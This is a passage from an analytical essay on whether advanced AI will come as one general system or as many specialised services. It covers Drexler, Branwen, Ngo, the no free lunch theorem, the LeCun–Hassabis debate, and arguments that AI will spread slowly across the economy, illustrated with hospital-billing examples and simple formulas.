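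Drexler hoped that people would stay in charge of the important decisions. Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that competition will push people out of that role. In this debate, a "tool AI" only gives answers and a person decides what to do with them, while an agent takes actions itself. Google Maps is a tool that gives directions, but its users would rather reach their destination without driving.

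Branwen's economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when only part of it speeds up. If a machine does a share $p$ of the work and becomes $k$ times as fast, the whole process speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/k}$$

Suppose each hospital claim takes ten minutes, nine for the AI and one for a clerk who checks the result. If the AI becomes nine times as fast, its share falls to one minute and the whole job takes two, a fivefold gain. Even an infinitely fast AI would make the job only ten times as fast as it was originally, because the clerk would still need a minute. The better the AI gets, the more the hospital gains by removing the clerk. The clerk may also stop being useful as a check. Branwen notes that in chess contests between mixed teams of people and computers, the humans had become a source of mistakes by about 2007.

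The drawbacks of keeping people involved may be much greater outside an office. Peter McCluskey, whom Hanson quotes, considered an AI searching for a cure for cancer. Drexler would have people divide the work into narrower goals and check them, which McCluskey thought might delay the cure by hours or months. A delay of months would be a strong reason to use an agent instead.

Drexler accepts part of this. He expects people to hand over decisions that depend on speed but keep strategic ones, where there is time to compare proposals and mistakes do more harm. Branwen accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow the change or stop it in some places. So they disagree mainly about how many decisions depend on speed, like trading shares, and how many allow time for deliberation, like choosing a company's strategy.

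Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to learn from, which experiment to run next and how long to think about each problem. It can also do anything a tool can by only giving answers, assuming it has had enough experience to learn when other actions don't help. Under that assumption, even a hospital that wanted only advice would do at least as well with an agent.

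But an agent can be narrow. A program that trades shares all day without supervision is an agent, even though it can't write a letter. Drexler's services included agents with limited tasks. Branwen therefore makes a good case against involving a person in every decision, but gives much less reason to expect one system to do every task.

### Tasks that don't divide neatly

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the report with Drexler at length, criticized the division of tasks itself. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he agreed that AI services might replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anybody built a single superhuman AGI. He expected problems later, because a service powerful enough to do a large job alone is hard to make safe, and many weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a single agent.

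Ngo's example was writing the comments, which required an overall impression of Drexler's ideas. That impression came from reading and conversation, and it kept changing during the writing. It's hard to see how one service could hold it while another wrote the sentences. Similarly, a clerk handling a disputed hospital bill may find something in the doctor's notes that changes how they read the insurer's rules, which may then send them back to the notes. Ngo didn't deny that a good AI might have parts. But Drexler's scheme would work only if people understood the parts and how they fit together, and developers had often got better results by letting a system learn its own internal structure.

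Even when work can be divided into separate tasks, people use most of the same mental abilities for all of them. If billing, chemistry and grid repair all require reading, planning and arithmetic, it may be cheaper to build those abilities once. It would be cheaper still if the system could learn a new task as quickly as a person, because nobody would have to train another service. Ngo argued that such a system would be an AGI under another name. A service that coordinates the others raises the same difficulty, because it would need a broad understanding of the world to choose which ones to combine.

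The blogger Scott Alexander was more sympathetic. In *Book Review* (2019), he compared AI services to machines that replace muscle. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one human body, but engineers built a car, a crane and a gun. Similarly, he saw no reason to write a single AI that both translated languages and played Go.

Yet Alexander wasn't sure what to do about problems with few past examples, such as planning a defence against a nuclear attack. Drexler agreed that these might need an AI that knows a lot about the whole world, reasons across many fields and learns as it goes, but said that such an AI would still be a service and needn't be an agent. This stretches the meaning of "service" a long way. The difference may matter enormously for safety, if the AI has no goals beyond the job, but such a service would still give users both breadth and transfer. Alexander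 also wondered whether agents might be easier to train than services, and whether high intelligence could stay separate from agency for ever, but reached no firm conclusion.

### AGI as a group of systems

A newer version of the services idea starts from today's AI agents. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork", a group of agents that together can do every task people routinely do, although no single agent can do them all. They credit Drexler with an earlier form of the idea. They worry most that a patchwork could form without anyone planning it or noticing.

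For example, a group of AI agents can produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. Agent A receives the request and has agent B search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D writes and runs code to find trends in the figures, and agent A combines everything into a summary.

The example would be more convincing if the agents clearly needed different skills. A single general-purpose model can do all four jobs if it has a search engine, a document reader and a way to run code. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the members of a group may be copies of one model. They also observed that most models couldn't yet manage software tasks that take people more than about three hours. The leading models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so fewer jobs require a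 group.

Cost may be a better reason to expect a patchwork. Suppose the hospital has 100,000 claims to process. A leading model costs 50 cents a claim, while a small specialist costs 2 cents but can handle only the 90% that are routine. Using the leading model for everything costs $50,000. Sending the routine claims to the specialist cuts that to $6,800, saving $43,200. However, if both prices fall to a tenth, the saving falls to $4,320, which may not pay for building and maintaining the specialist. Tomašev and colleagues expect specialists to stay slightly cheaper even when leading models become much cheaper, but a slight advantage may not cover those expenses.

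A patchwork also needs its members to find one another and exchange work. Companies have introduced shared standards for this, including Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent, which connects agents to each other. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of these standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents. While connecting each agent takes a lot of work, the network stays sparse and its collective ability stays limited. If standards remove almost all of that work, the network could grow very quickly. General ability would then come from connecting many limited AIs, whereas the God-in-a-box assumption usually has people building a general AI first and then connecting it to the world.

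It would then be hard to say when AGI had arrived, because nobody owns the whole network and can test it the way a company tests a single system. Tomašev and colleagues propose tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents routinely solve but individual agents can't, and looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. The change could be gradual, or it could be sudden if somebody introduced a much better coordinator and agents that had existed for months began to work well together.

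### What has happened since 2019

OpenAI published GPT-2, an early large language model, a month after Drexler's report. Within about four years, one model could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. Companies had expected to need separate systems for many of these jobs. Drexler had written that it was difficult to imagine what it could mean for a single system to generalise across the whole range of human knowledge. He has since acknowledged that he pictured specialised systems behind specialised services.

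Ngo was closer to the truth on this point. Many tasks did draw on the same abilities, and it was cheaper to train those abilities once. A general-purpose model can also take on some new tasks from written instructions, without further training. For the insurer's new payment scheme, the hospital might now give a model the rules and a few worked examples, and skip most of the work of building a new service. It would still have to test the result and watch for errors. Specialist systems remain important in some fields, and how they compare with general models depends partly on how well abilities transfer between tasks.

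The way people use these models looks much more like Drexler's forecast. Companies sell coding assistants, customer-service agents and tools for writing up medical notes, and several such products may run on the same model with different harnesses. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler points out that AI systems made of several components have become dominant and that coordinating them has become central. He now describes AI as "a resource, not a thing". That description fits the products, but it doesn't make the forecast of separate systems correct, because the components are often copies of one model with different instructions. The roughly 10,000 agents that found the Navier–Stokes solution show that dividing the work can help a great deal, but using many agents doesn't prove that they need different skills.

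The separation of learning from competence has also held up fairly well. Developers still do most training centrally and then release a fixed version to everybody, though models can now learn a good deal from the material a user gives them. Drexler was less accurate about what people would want. He thought the practical incentives to build general agents were surprisingly weak, but the leading AI companies now compete to sell agents that can do as wide a range of work as possible, much as Branwen expected.

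Progress since 2019 has been lumpier across tasks than Hanson's comparison with firms would suggest, because one new model can improve thousands of products at once. It has been more gradual over time, with each generation somewhat more general than the last and no single release taking AI from narrow to fully general. Forecasters therefore can't treat hospital billing and drug design as separate technologies that advance at their own pace. If both products run on the same model, an upgrade can improve them at the same time, and a flaw can affect both.

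## The case that no intelligence is fully general

Drexler thought people could build a general AI but would do better without one. Other critics think nobody can build one, because no mind, human or artificial, is general in the way the God-in-a-box assumption requires. Some doubt that the term "general intelligence" means anything. If these critics are right, a fully general AI will never arrive, so no forecast of its arrival date can be correct.

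### As many intelligences as goals

The psychologist Steven Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. Nobody can judge a strategy without knowing both. In basketball, a strategy that is clever for a team trying to win would be stupid if the team wanted to lose, and one that works under professional rules may fail under college rules. Pinker concludes that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. On this view, engineers will keep building better gadgets but will never find one algorithm that solves everything.

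The premise is sound, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A strategy suits only some goals, but one person can pick a different strategy for each goal. A good basketball coach could work out how to win, how to lose without anyone noticing, and what to change when the league rewrites its rules. José Luis Ricón replies similarly in Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* that Pinker's own definition is enough to make sense of generality. A system is more general if it can attain more of the goals that people give it. Monkeys and parrots can learn, with training, to attain some goals, but when Ricón was writing, only people could write a program from a description.

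Ricón accepts that specialised systems will still beat general ones in their own fields. Engineers who know exactly what the task is can design everything around it, even etching the algorithm into a chip. So a general AI might never predict protein shapes as well as AlphaFold does. But it could recognise that a job calls for a specialised system and then build or run one, as people do, so a drug company would still get the protein shapes it needs.

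In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of Wired magazine, listed five assumptions behind the expectation that superhuman AI would soon take over: that AI is already getting smarter at an exponential rate, that it will become general-purpose like human intelligence, that silicon can reproduce human intelligence, that intelligence can grow without limit, and that a superintelligence could solve most of our problems. He found no evidence for any of them. His judgment about AI's rate of progress has held up poorly, but his objections to generality don't depend on it.

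One of those objections is that intelligence has many dimensions. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, and a squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could. Kelly infers that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. That goes too far, since an AI could be better than people on every dimension that a particular job requires. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper of February 2026, also rejects the idea of a single underlying capacity, but it keeps the term "general intelligence" for success at a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments. A hospital can test an AI for that kind of breadth without comparing its intelligence with an animal's.

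Kelly's other objection is that engineers always face trade-offs. A Swiss army knife does many things fairly well but none very well, and Kelly expects the same of a mind that tries to do everything. This is true when resources are fixed. A knife of a given weight can have a better blade or a better screwdriver, but not both. But AI companies keep increasing the resources they use, and a large general model can beat a small specialist that cost far less to train. A general tool also doesn't have to be the best at anything. People take most of their photographs on phones, although a good camera takes better ones.

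Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, go further than Pinker and argue that an agent on its own isn't intelligent at all. In their example, a battery, a wire and a socket can light a bulb only together, so the ability to light it belongs to the whole set. Likewise, they argue, the ability to perform a task belongs to an agent together with its context, which may include tools, language and other people. An AI that runs a hospital's billing does so as part of a system that includes its login, the records and the people who know the unwritten rules.

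Somebody has to give a general-purpose AI the context for a problem. That is a good reason to doubt that it could start on any problem at once, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could work on many kinds of problem. Similarly, one kind of battery can power a torch, a radio and a clock, because manufacturers agreed on standard sizes.

### No free lunch

Critics of AGI often appeal to a mathematical result called the "no free lunch" theorem. David Wolpert proved a version for learning in 1996, and he and William Macready proved one for search in 1997. According to AISafety.info's *What are the no free lunch theorems?*, every learning algorithm does equally well when averaged over all possible learning tasks.

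For questions with yes-or-no answers, the precise statement is as follows. Take a finite set of inputs, each with a correct label of yes or no. A learner sees the correct labels of some inputs, chosen without regard to their labels, and predicts the rest. Then for every learner $A$,

$$\frac{1}{|F|} \sum_{f \in F} \text{acc}(A, f) = \frac{1}{2}$$

Here $F$ is the set of all possible labellings, $|F|$ is the number of them, and $\text{acc}(A, f)$ is the expected share of unseen inputs that the learner $A$ labels correctly when $f$ is the true labelling.

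Suppose a hospital has sent an insurer three claims, A, B and C. The hospital knows whether the insurer paid A and B, and wants to predict whether it will pay C. Each claim is either paid or not, so there are $2^3 = 8$ possible combinations of outcomes. A simple predictor might assign C the same outcome as B.

| A | B | Guess for C | If the insurer pays C | If the insurer refuses C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
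| Paid | Paid | Paid | Right | Wrong |
| Paid | Refused | Refused | Wrong | Right |
| Refused | Paid | Paid | Right | Wrong |
| Refused | Refused | Refused | Wrong | Right |

The last two columns cover all eight labellings, and the predictor is right in four of them. A predictor that always guesses the opposite of B is right in the other four. Any predictor, however sophisticated, must make one guess in each row, and each row contains one labelling where C is paid and one where it isn't. So every predictor averages 50%, including one that tosses a coin.

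This result depends entirely on giving each labelling the same weight, so it is less damaging to general intelligence than it sounds. Equal weighting is equivalent to assuming that the insurer tosses a coin for every claim. If it did, A and B would be no help in predicting C, however intelligent the predictor.

Real insurers follow rules, so the eight labellings are not equally likely. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the insurer pays all three claims, a 30% chance that it refuses all three, and a 40% chance split equally among the other six labellings. The predictor that copies B is now right about 73% of the time, and its opposite about 27%. One learner can therefore be much better than another when some patterns are more likely than others.

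In larger problems, the labellings that nobody will ever meet vastly outnumber the rest. If a claim form has 20 boxes to tick, there are 1,048,576 ways to fill it in, and $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ ways for an insurer to decide which forms to pay. A programmer could write fewer than $2^{1{,}001}$ of those as rules of 1,000 bits or less. A learner could do no better than chance on almost all the possible labellings and still master every rule that an insurer would plausibly use. The forum post *No free lunch theorem is irrelevant* similarly objects to citing the theorem against AGI, because the theorem concerns random, uniformly distributed data.

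Calling the theorem irrelevant goes a little too far, because it does show that a learner can succeed only by assuming, rightly, that some patterns are more likely than others. An AI that has learned from old insurance claims will do well on a new payment scheme only to the extent that the new scheme resembles the old ones in ways the AI can pick up.

### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 two of the best-known people in AI argued in public about whether general intelligence exists. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then leaving Meta, started the argument on the podcast The Information Bottleneck (*EP20*, 2025). The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes both sides.

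LeCun said that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". People use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but in LeCun's view human intelligence is highly specialised and its generality is an illusion. LeCun's main example was chess, which people play terribly compared with machines because they can't hold enough possible sequences of moves in memory. In an earlier talk, reported in Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence*, LeCun said the illusion arises because people never notice the problems they can't imagine.

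Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well in every environment a computer could simulate. Hassabis conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of data it learns from, as the no free lunch theorem implies. But he argued that a general system's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and he considers both human brains and AI foundation models approximate Turing machines in this sense. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess, as well as science and the Boeing 747, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

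The point about Turing machines is the weaker part of this reply, since a laptop is Turing-complete too and nobody would expect it to learn hospital billing. The 747 is better evidence, because it shows that abilities that evolved for hunting and gathering also work for designing aircraft. But no single person could design a 747. It took thousands of specialists, who built on centuries of other people's work, so the example is better evidence of the breadth of human society than of the breadth of one brain.

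Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and Shwartz-Ziv answered at greater length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (February 2026). They deny that they had confused the two terms and think people lack both kinds of intelligence. They argue that even if the brain is roughly Turing-complete, which they don't think is obvious, people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. This is true, but the example of the claim forms suggests why it matters less than it seems to. Most problems outside that fraction have no pattern, so no mind could learn them and nobody would want them solved.

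LeCun and Hassabis disagree less than their language suggests. Commenters on *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* noticed that LeCun expects machines to eventually surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent. One commenter pointed out that most people would call this AGI, although another replied that it doesn't make the machines general. In January 2026, Hassabis called the models of the time "nowhere near" human-level AGI, according to Fortune (2026). A forecaster would learn more from their disagreement about methods, because LeCun thinks companies will never reach human-level intelligence just by scaling up language models.

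### Adaptation instead of generality

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI as the goal of the field. They argue that a useful definition of the goal has to pass three tests, and that the popular definitions each fail at least one:

- **It must be feasible.** Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence fails, because no system with finite resources can do well in every computable environment.
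- **It must be internally consistent.** Hassabis has described AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task that people can. This fails because a definition limited to human tasks, and only the cognitive ones, isn't really general.
- **It must be assessable.** OpenAI's definition, about outperforming people at most economically valuable work, fails because testers would need an ever-growing set of benchmarks.

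The consistency test is largely an objection to the word "general". Goldfeder and colleagues reply that the wording of a field's goal affects what researchers build, and that copying people is too narrow an aim because many useful tasks are beyond human ability. That may be a good reason for researchers to change their goal, but a forecaster can drop the word "general" and ask when AI will be able to do any cognitive task that people can.

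One argument for the feasibility test is that a system which divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each. This would be a problem if every task needed its own share, but a child who has learned to add can do any of infinitely many sums without learning each one separately. How much a system can do with a finite budget depends on how much its tasks have in common.

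They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" (SAI) in place of AGI. An AI has SAI if it can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. They measure progress by how fast a system learns something new. Suppose one AI masters the insurer's new payment scheme in an afternoon, from 50 claims, and another needs three months and 50,000 claims. By that measure, the first is further along, even if the second can currently do more jobs.

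Goldfeder and colleagues say the existing definition closest to theirs is François Chollet's. In 2019 Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC-AGI tests, defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns skills over some range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it has had, and how far the new tasks differ from that experience. Like Pinker, Chollet ties intelligence to a setting, since nobody can calculate the efficiency without first specifying the tasks. He also wrote that human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense". Goldfeder and colleagues call this a contradiction in terms and reject Chollet's view that researchers should measure AI against people in particular.

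SAI is a more demanding standard than many definitions of AGI. An AI that could quickly learn to beat people at everything they do would be very close to a God in a box. The difference is the time it would need to adapt, which matters to forecasters for the same reason as the wait for a new service in Drexler's scheme. The definition doesn't limit that time or specify which tasks count as useful.

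It is also unclear whether SAI would be one system or many. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that the same AI shouldn't fold both proteins and laundry. When a developer trains a model on several tasks, the tasks can compete for the same parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so that improving one makes another worse. Goldfeder and colleagues expect a combined system to perform worse than a specialist at protein folding, unless it specialises internally, like the translation system in Drexler's example. This is a large exception, because some large language models already specialise internally, and the drug company wouldn't need to know which part of such a model had handled its protein.

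Their doubts about language models rest partly on a calculation of LeCun's. These models write one token, or short piece of text, at a time. If each token has an independent chance $e$ of ruining the answer, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1 - e)^n$$

If each token had a 0.1% chance of error and no error could be corrected, a 1,000-token answer would be right about 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer less than once in 20,000 attempts. But today's agents can test their work and fix their mistakes, and they couldn't finish day-long software tasks otherwise.

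### Specialised by design

Even if a general system is possible, people might be wise not to use one. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) argue this on security and engineering grounds in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*. They call a system general if outside users can ask it to do many different tasks, however complicated it is inside. A large company that sells one product is specialised in this sense, although its staff also do accounting, sales and recruitment.

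El-Mhamdi and colleagues' best argument rests on least privilege, an old principle of computer security that each part of a system should have only the access it needs. A hospital could let its billing AI read claims but not send email or open patients' psychiatric notes. An attacker who took control of the AI could then read only the claims. An assistant that does everything for everybody needs access to everything. Engineers can also test a part more thoroughly when it has one well-defined job. The paper's example is SHA-256, a function that turns any file into a short fingerprint. Researchers have been able to study it for decades because it does nothing else, and much of the world's software now relies on it.

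They also argue that training a model to be general makes it easier to attack. Developers need huge and varied collections of text, mostly from the web, and the more varied the collection, the harder it is to spot private or malicious material in it. A model that accepts long and varied instructions also gives attackers more room to slip in their own.

To their credit, they also present the other side's best statistical argument, which is known as Stein's paradox. Suppose an analyst wants to estimate three unrelated quantities and has one noisy measurement of each. The obvious method is to take each measurement at face value. But when the errors are independent and follow the same bell curve, the analyst can expect a smaller total squared error by adjusting all the estimates together. One such method multiplies every measurement by

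$$1 - \frac{k - 2}{x_1^2 + x_2^2 + \dots + x_k^2}$$

where $k$ is the number of quantities and each $x$ is a measurement in units of its standard error. Measurements of 2, 2 and 1 give a factor of $1 - 1/9$, or about 0.89, so the estimates become roughly 1.78, 1.78 and 0.89. Any one estimate may get worse, but the expected total error falls whatever the true values are. Learning about several things at once can therefore help even when they have nothing to do with each other. El-Mhamdi and colleagues answer that the combined method may need much more computing power, and that it is safe only if all the data are.

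Hospitals can get some of the benefits of both designs by running a general-purpose model in a harness that offers only billing and opens only the claims database. By El-Mhamdi and colleagues' definition, the result is a specialised system, even though the same model might be used to design drugs elsewhere. This limits the damage an attacker could do in any one hospital, but every hospital would still inherit any weaknesses from the model's training. The argument that people should build specialised systems also doesn't show that they will. El-Mhamdi and colleagues themselves note that software companies have strong commercial reasons to combine everything in one product, as Microsoft has done with its office software.

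### How much breadth a forecast needs

The claim that one AI could solve any problem is false if taken literally. No learner can beat chance on average over every possible problem, and no finite machine can do well in every environment. But the problems people bring to an AI are ones that somebody has noticed, can describe and has some reason to think are solvable, not a random sample of all possible problems. An AI that could handle only the range of problems people handle now would still transform hospitals, drug companies and power companies.

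These arguments also do not imply that an AI can be no broader than a human. Kelly places the human mind in one corner of a huge space of possible minds, and Goldfeder and colleagues stress how many useful tasks humans cannot do. If people are as narrow as these critics believe, an AI could be much broader.

The critics have more to say against transfer. In *Commodity Intelligence*, Rao thinks that people confuse two meanings of "general". Current models have general knowledge, as a quiz contestant does, because they learned from what is widely known. People mistake this for a universal ability to solve problems, but the models get worse as they move away from their training data. If Rao is right, the hospital might get excellent help with an ordinary claim and poor help with a payment scheme that nobody has written about. The no free lunch theorem doesn't determine how quickly performance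 falls off. That depends on how much new problems resemble old ones, which researchers have to find out by testing.

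## The case that deployment proceeds task by task even if the AI is general

Even if a company were about to finish an AI that could do any cognitive task a person can, hospitals, drug companies and power companies might still take decades to put it to full use. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for this in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal", as they do electricity and the internet, because they think people will absorb it much like earlier general-purpose technologies and can stay in control of it in the process.

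### Four stages with different speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from the laboratory to society into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns them into products. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider process by which use spreads, sometimes through changes to organisations, customs and laws. Hospital billing might go through the stages like this:

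| Stage | What happens | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | A laboratory trains a model that can reason about insurance rules | Research, data and computing power |
| Innovation | A software company builds a billing product on the model | Making the product reliable enough to sell |
| Adoption | The accounts office starts to use the product | Staff learning where it helps and where it fails |
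| Diffusion | Hospitals and insurers reorganise billing around it | Contracts, regulation and agreement among many organisations |

The God-in-a-box assumption treats the last three stages as instantaneous. A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day. But in a September 2025 guide to the essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that "deployment is not diffusion". A clerk with access to a billing AI may never open it, or may use it only to tidy up emails.

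They accept that more general methods reduce the work of building each product. They picture progress as a ladder on which each rung lets a programmer get a computer to do a new task with less effort. Programmers once had to write out the logic for every task. Machine learning let them collect examples instead, and large language models have made a translation product almost trivial to build. They doubt that the ladder reaches a top rung where the AI does everything out of the box and nobody has to build products, because for many tasks developers can find out what goes wrong only by putting a system to use.

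### Learning from use

In *Lab vs. Life*, an assessment of the essay published in Second Thoughts, the entrepreneur Steve Newman illustrates this with two AI systems. AlphaZero needed about three hours of practice against itself to play chess better than any human. Waymo's self-driving cars have taken about 20 years to develop, because engineers had to test each improvement on real roads. Some problems were hard to foresee, such as the cars honking at one another in the middle of the night when they crowded into a parking lot to wait for passengers.

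The stages form a loop, because a product needs an invention and the next improvement may need a record of the product's mistakes. If a power company requires five successive year-long rounds of trials, they will take five years even if the laboratory can retrain its model overnight.

Narayanan and Kapoor's example from medicine is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool worked well in internal tests by Epic, a company that sells software for patient records, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting sepsis that doctors already suspected. A more capable AI might have noticed this flaw, as a careful statistician could have. The case shows why hospitals insist on trials, but not that trials of better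 systems will always take as long.

Narayanan and Kapoor also point to an earlier review of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individual people will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old, and none used the type of network behind today's language models. They conclude that where mistakes have serious consequences, new methods come into use decades after they are invented, mainly for safety reasons. Another possible explanation is that the newer methods did not predict such things much better.

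The need for reliability also helps explain why people might adopt the same model quickly for some tasks and slowly for others. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan finds AI research tools more useful than agents that shop online. A user can read and correct a research tool's report, whereas a shopping agent takes actions that can be costly. By the same logic, a hospital might let an AI draft appeals to insurers years before it lets the AI pay refunds, even though paying refunds may be no harder.

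Some of what an AI would need to learn isn't available to a laboratory. Firms keep valuable knowledge secret, and much of the rest exists only in their employees' heads. New knowledge about people often requires experiments on people, as in drug trials, and Narayanan and Kapoor think societies will not and should not let AI developers expand such experiments rapidly.

### What factories had to change

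Electricity is a good test of whether generality leads to rapid use, because an electric motor can drive many kinds of machine, including looms, lathes and pumps. Engineers had working dynamos, which generate electricity, in the 1870s, and the light bulb by 1879. Yet at the turn of the century, only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. These figures come from the economist Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), as reported in Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*.

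In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned heavy overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. When owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor, they gained almost nothing, according to Buteau's *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, a summary of David's argument. The gains came later, when they gave each machine its own small motor. They could then remove the shafts, put up lighter single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order materials passed through them. They also had to reorganise the work, giving workers more autonomy and changing how they hired and trained people.

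Productivity growth in American manufacturing picked up sharply only after the First World War, nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the increase to this new kind of factory. In *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, DeLong puts the delay at nearly half a century, counting from the invention of the dynamo, and expects AI to follow a similar path.

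A hospital that uses AI to fill in the same forms, which the same clerks then check, is like the owner who replaced only the engine. The hospital might gain far more if its AI system and the insurer's settled each claim during treatment, but then both organisations would have to change their records, contracts and rules at the same time.

The comparison is less useful for predicting how long this will take. The economist Paul Krugman calls electrification a good precedent but gives equal weight to others. These include the boom after the Second World War, which radical new technologies didn't cause, and the computer-driven boom of the 1990s, which ended disappointingly early. AI also differs from the motor because it could help plan the changes needed to use it. Factory owners spent decades finding out by experiment how to lay out their factories for motors. An AI could draft a plan for the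 new billing system in an afternoon, although it couldn't make the insurer agree to it.

### Weak links

Even where an organisation adopts AI quickly, the benefit depends on the work that AI doesn't speed up. This point is central to *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* (The Gradient, 2023), by Arjun Ramani, a journalist, and Zhengdong Wang, a research engineer at Google DeepMind. They imagine an economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings. If AI makes writing 100 times as productive and does nothing for construction, the economy may only double in size, because people still need buildings and think-pieces can't replace them.

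The idea goes back to the economist William Baumol, who observed in the 1960s that the sectors that improve least can hold back the rest. Technology has made televisions and food much cheaper, but people still need hospitals and schools, where productivity has risen slowly. Those services therefore take up a growing share of spending.

A simple formula gives roughly Ramani and Wang's result. Let output be the harmonic mean of two equally important tasks:

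$$Y = \frac{2}{\frac{1}{x_1} + \frac{1}{x_2}}$$

Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts of writing and construction relative to their levels before AI, so both start at 1. If writing rises to 100 and construction stays at 1, output is $2/(0.01 + 1)$, or about 1.98. Even unlimited writing would raise output only to 2. This is the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law, which Branwen applied to people who check an AI's work.

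The harmonic mean assumes that writing is a poor substitute for construction. A more general formula lets that vary:

$$Y = \left(\frac{x_1^{\rho} + x_2^{\rho}}{2}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

The higher the value of $\rho$, the more easily one task can replace the other. Setting $\rho = -1$ gives the harmonic mean again.

| How well the tasks replace each other | Value of $\rho$ | Output if AI multiplies one task by 100 | Output if AI multiplies both by 100 |
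|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Approaches $-\infty$ | 1 | 100 |
| Poorly | $-1$ | 1.98 | 100 |
| Moderately | Approaches 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Perfectly | 1 | 50.5 | 100 |

So the size of the weak-link effect depends heavily on whether people can replace the slow task with something else. If patients can get reliable advice from an AI instead of visiting a clinic, a shortage of clinics matters less. Ramani and Wang acknowledge in a footnote that the exact figure depends on how demand responds to prices and incomes. When AI speeds up both tasks equally, substitution makes no difference, and output rises 100-fold in every row.

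Suppose there are many equally important tasks, and AI makes each automated task 100 times as productive. By the same arithmetic, automating half the tasks only about doubles output. Automating 90% of them raises it about 9-fold, 99% about 50-fold, and all of them 100-fold. Weak links therefore don't always make change gradual. If companies automated tasks at a steady rate, the economy would grow modestly for a long time and then extremely fast as they reached the last few.

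Ramani and Wang also apply the argument to research. Suppose a drug company's scientists have to summarise papers and then pipette fluids into test tubes, and AI automates only the summaries. Better AI can bring at most one large gain, and after that discovery can speed up only as much as the pipetting does. They quote the economist Matt Clancy, who compares invention to a class project in which nobody may leave until everyone has finished. Clancy argues that growth doesn't accelerate at all if some of the work can't be automated. This is a serious objection to Good's intelligence explosion if AI research contains a step that machines can't do.

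They reply to people who expect AI to automate AI research that many of the same obstacles apply there, and that intelligent machines alone wouldn't automate the rest of research and development. Some of the obstacles they listed have since disappeared. For example, they quoted an estimate that a further tenfold increase in the computing power used to train models was impractical, but AI companies have now gone well beyond that. The weak-link argument doesn't depend on such estimates, because one slow step is enough to hold back the whole process.

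### The argument in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their main conclusion. *At a glance*, a guide to their essays, still lists the 2025 essay as foundational, and they are expanding it into a book. But they have had to explain why AI now writes most software but has not replaced software engineers.

In a 2026 interview, Mounk's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan compared cognitive work to a sandwich. About a third of a software engineer's work is deciding what to build and how, a third is writing and fixing the code, and a third is delivering it, which includes checking it, fitting it into a customer's systems and answering for any failures. AI has reduced the time the middle layer takes. By the weak-link formula, making a third of the work infinitely fast raises output by only half. Narayanan adds that the other two layers have grown to fill the time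 saved, and that the number of employed software engineers is still rising.

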